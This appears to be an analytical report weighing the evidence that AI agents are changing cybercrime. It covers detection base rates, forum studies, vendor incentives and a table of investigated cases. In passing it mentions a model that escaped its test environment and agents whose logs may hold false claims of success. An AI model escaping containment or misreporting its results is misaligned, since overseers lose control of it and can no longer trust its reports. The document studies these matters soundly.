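Even with a fair sample, investigators would struggle to tell from a victim's systems whether a person or an agent had sent a command. Suppose they examine 1,000 break-ins, recognise half of those that involved agents and wrongly see an agent in 2% of the others. If agents took part in 100 break-ins, the investigators would report 68, including 18 mistakes. If agents took part in only ten, they would report about 25, including about 20 mistakes. Early estimates could therefore be too high even if investigators miss many real cases.

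Tenable counted seven incidents involving agents between November 2025 and August 2026. The total includes the suspected espionage in Taiwan and a model that escaped from its test environment without any attacker's help, so at most five were crimes for money. The count covers only incidents that had become public, and the spread of ARTEX soon made it out of date.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites an FBI count of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The count does not measure break-ins, and it probably misses victims who never realised that a criminal had used AI.

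### What criminals discuss on forums

Researchers can also study what criminals tell one another. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed more than 3,000 of them by hand. They later added threads up to 10 July 2026.

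The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. People who could already program used it to save time, while beginners got little out of it and were often better off with ready-made scripts. In early 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, mostly for ordinary programming. The agents they discussed mainly handled dull administrative work and social media bots. The researchers' main advice to industry, governments and police is "don't panic".

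Hughes and colleagues argue that if agents were transforming cybercrime, somebody would be selling tools or sharing guides on the forums. The test is reasonable because forum members have traded both for years, but criminals do not need to buy software they can download for free. ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, the month the forum data ends, so the study could not have captured its spread.

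The researchers did find that, since January, members had been requesting and advertising AI "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. This change fits wider use of agents, but the paper does not show how many of the skills were for hacking.

The 2026 sample could also exaggerate AI coding and overlook some of what criminals do with agents. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had found in earlier work that this method favoured long discussions of AI coding and missed other, more common uses.

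Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they studied forums anyone can join, so they could not see private groups or larger criminal operations. This is the most important limitation of their study. A suspect who sends stolen credentials to a Telegram group, as the French-speaking one did, might never mention the work on an open forum.

Sundriyal and colleagues studied nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, with nearly 68,000 posts from February 2018 to January 2026. Members often discussed AI in communities that taught techniques, but rarely in those about forging documents, targeting banks or laundering money. Fraudsters may be learning about AI more than they use it, or they may discuss new tools in the communities meant for teaching. A small group, 8.8% of the accounts, produced 48.4% of the posts and comments, so the number of posts about AI is a poor guide to how many members use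 it.

### Does every attacker use AI?

These studies can be reconciled with Hultquist's statement, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, that we can assume all threat actors use AI "in some capacity". He and the forum researchers are mostly talking about different people. GTIG tracks groups that carry out serious attacks, while open forums attract many beginners and small-time fraudsters. Nearly every serious group could be using AI even if most beginners gain little from it.

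Hultquist's further claim, that all these attackers' operations "have benefited", is much harder to support, because using a tool does not prove that it helped. JADEPUFFER's agent encrypted a company's records but failed to save the key, which left the attacker with little to sell. To know whether AI helped each group, GTIG would need some idea of how the group would have done without it.

### Do agents increase the harm?

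Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the extra harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It argues that the main danger is criminals' ability to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, rather than new exploits. This is a reasonable reply to sceptics who point out that the techniques are old. But Anthropic does not compare the criminals it caught with similar criminals who had no AI, so it cannot measure how much harm AI added.

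Criminals using the name ShinyHunters were already stealing data on a large scale, which provides a rough comparison. In the first half of 2025, Mandiant saw attackers telephone employees and persuade them to give access to their companies' online software. The victims later received ransom demands under the ShinyHunters name. In another campaign, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6395 broke into a software provider, stole login tokens for many of its customers and used them to enter the customers' systems.

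The 2026 affiliate's token theft was similar to earlier ones, and Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025. Agents may have made the 2026 theft quicker or cheaper, but criminals could already do this kind of damage without them.

AWS argues that the firewall attacker reached a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. This is most convincing for the programming, since one person or a very small group produced many tools in several programming languages. It is less convincing for the break-ins, because a script that tries common passwords could break into 600 firewalls in 39 days, or about 15 a day. Some of the harm would probably have happened anyway, since other criminals would have found some of the same firewalls.

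Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. If an agent lets a criminal attack three times as many organisations but halves the success rate, the number of victims rises by 50%. Total losses might rise by less than that if the extra victims are small, or by more if the agent is better at finding valuable data.

Companies also describe the change differently. Anthropic called the August 2025 extortion case a "fundamental shift" and used the same phrase for the espionage campaign in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal of the espionage report that pointed to a high failure rate.

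Tenable compared the Taiwan attack, JADEPUFFER and the lone operator in Zhuhai, and called the agents' methods "additive, not transformative". It found that the agents used familiar techniques, but faster and on more systems at once. This description fits the criminal cases better, although a large enough gain in speed could still do a lot of damage. Tenable is less careful when it cites the lone operator as evidence that the barrier to such attacks is collapsing, because that operator's agent had no confirmed break-ins.

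### Who finds the cases, and who reports them

Companies that sell security or AI products write most of the reports. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. SecurityWeek describes Google as "straddling both sides" because it makes Gemini and also tries to stop attackers who use AI.

Reports of misuse may embarrass Anthropic, but they also advertise how capable its models are and how well it catches criminals. Outsiders cannot check its statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

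Reports from companies with a commercial interest can still be accurate, and some of the most useful findings are ones a company had little reason to exaggerate. AWS described an attacker who kept failing despite having AI, even though Amazon sells AI services. Tenable, which sells security products, found nothing transformative in the attackers' methods.

Investigators also depend on criminals' mistakes, which is harder to correct for. The lone operator, the PaperCut operator, the firewall attacker, the owners of Recon and exploit_agent, and UAT-10147 all left files where outsiders could find them. The public record does not show what share of such operations investigators find. These six cases imply a total of about 12 if investigators find half, or about 300 if they find one in 50.

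Careful criminals may be using agents more skilfully without being detected. But agents may make their users easier to catch, as when the lone operator's agent put the operator's files on the internet. If so, evidence from exposed servers would make agents look more common among criminals than they are.

Most reports also leave out the victims' names, so readers cannot ask a victim what happened. Two companies could describe the same break-in without outsiders noticing, and a count based on their reports would include it twice.

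### Which cases have several investigators confirmed?

The cases differ a good deal in how many organisations have published their own findings:

| Case | Main evidence | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | The operator's files and attacks on victims' servers | GreyNoise, Blackpoint, Hunt.io and Arctic Wolf |
| ARTEX | Intrusions and exposed consoles | Several security companies and US agencies |
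| Lone operator in Zhuhai | The agent's session logs | Unit 42 |
| UAT-10147 | Files on the group's server | Cisco Talos |
| JADEPUFFER | Code captured during the attacks | Sysdig |
| FortiGate firewalls | The attacker's files | AWS |
| Recon and exploit_agent | Files on exposed servers | Google |
| Six-hour credential theft | An investigation of the break-in | Google, through Mandiant |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Activity on Claude accounts | Anthropic |
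| August 2025 extortion | Activity on Claude accounts | Anthropic |

News coverage can make one investigation look like several. The Hacker News, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) all describe the ShinyHunters cases, but all three rely on Anthropic's account. Tenable likewise relies on Unit 42 for its account of the lone operator.

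Recovered files strengthen the evidence for a case, even when only one company has them. They can include records of failures that the attacker had no reason to publicise, such as the firewall attacker's notes about failing against well-protected systems. But the files may contain an agent's false claims of success, so investigators need to check them against what happened on victims' systems.

Outsiders can check some details of the one-company cases. AWS published two internet addresses that the firewall attacker used, with dates, so firewall owners can search their records for them. A match would be good evidence that the attacker had connected, but it would not show whether AI was involved. To find that out, an outside investigator would need the attacker's files or the AI companies' records of what the attacker asked their models to do.
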